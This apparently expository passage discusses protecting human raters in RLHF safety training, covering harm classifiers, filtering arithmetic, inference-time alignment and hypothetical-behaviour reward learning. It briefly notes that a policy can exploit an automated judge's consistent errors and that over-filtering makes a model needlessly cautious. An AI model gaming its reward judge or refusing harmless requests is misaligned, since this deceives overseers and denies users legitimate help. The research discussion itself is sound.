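Automated judges are now fairly good at recognizing harmful text. Pandit and colleagues' classifier agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 67% of the time, though the tasks were different. GPT-4 and human evaluators also compared the starting model with the one from the third round. Their ratings imply that, on harmlessness, people would prefer the later model about 80% of the time and GPT-4 about 82%. The gap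 was wider on helpfulness, at 89% for people and 80% for GPT-4.

Close agreement on average can hide systematic mistakes. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model responded more to suspicious words than to meaning. For example, a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response was that this can't be done without a lockpick, so the character should call a locksmith or wait. People considered this safe, but the cost model gave it a high harm score. Some errors cancel out among human raters because they make different mistakes, but a single automated judge makes the same mistake every time, and the policy can learn to exploit it.

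A classifier with 92% accuracy is more useful for filtering what raters see than for labelling training data. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, and the classifier is right about 92% of the harmful ones and 92% of the harmless ones. It would block 920 harmful outputs and 7,920 harmless ones. Raters who read only the outputs that passed would see harmful ones 0.09% of the time instead of 1%. But about nine in ten of the outputs it blocked would be harmless, so a model trained to avoid everything blocked would become needlessly cautious.

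Someone therefore has to check the blocked outputs, and about one in ten of those is harmful, ten times the original share. A developer could send a small random sample to raters who have agreed to read such material. In a sample of 200, the raters would see about 21 harmful outputs, compared with 920 if they read everything blocked. The sample would show whether the classifier blocks too much but not what it misses, which is the greater danger when exploration produces a new kind of harmful output.

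Developers can also make outputs milder as the model writes them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm during generation. Raters would then see safer text, but they would be judging the adjusted responses, so their ratings would be misleading if the developer released the model without the same adjustment.

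These substitutes depend on people who read harmful text earlier, as the Kenyan labellers did for OpenAI's detector, but a developer can reuse their labels in many training runs. If labelling 10,000 harmful examples produces a classifier that prevents 4,000 harmful exposures in each run, then by the end of the third run the classifier has prevented more exposures than the labelling caused. A developer that shares its labels or classifier can also spare other companies' raters. Chen and colleagues' method gives up much of this protection because it needs people to judge outputs at every update.

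### Asking about hypothetical behaviour

An older idea is to ask people about actions that nobody has taken. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) first trained a model to predict what happens in an environment, such as a racing game. They then used the model to generate sequences of events, asked a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trained a reward model on the labels. The agent began acting in the environment only after that.

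The method generated four kinds of hypothetical behaviour: behaviour the reward model was uncertain about, behaviour it scored highly, behaviour it scored badly, and behaviour unlike anything in the data. High-scoring behaviour helps to reveal the model's mistakes, because the user may see that it is actually bad. Low-scoring behaviour supplies examples of danger that a careful agent would rarely meet. In a simple navigation task with simulated users, the reward model learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Agents trained by earlier methods failed 75% of the time.

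This works for a car because watching an imaginary crash hurts nobody. A rater of text, however, has to read a graphic account of cruelty to a child before judging it, and the account is just as graphic when the events are imaginary. Reddy and colleagues deliberately generate the worst behaviour they can, so applying their method directly to a language model would probably make rating more distressing.

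A developer could describe an output to raters instead of showing it to them. For example, the developer could ask whether a chatbot should include details of the injuries when someone wants a short account of a court case. Most people can answer that without reading the details. Their answers would help set a general rule, but they couldn't settle close cases, where the exact wording matters.

Hypothetical questions are much better at protecting users. If a chatbot advises someone to double the dose of a heart drug, the danger is that the person will do it. A doctor working as a rater can reject the same advice without being harmed, and no patient ever sees it. When the harm comes from acting on an answer, a developer can therefore do much of its exploration with expert raters before involving users.
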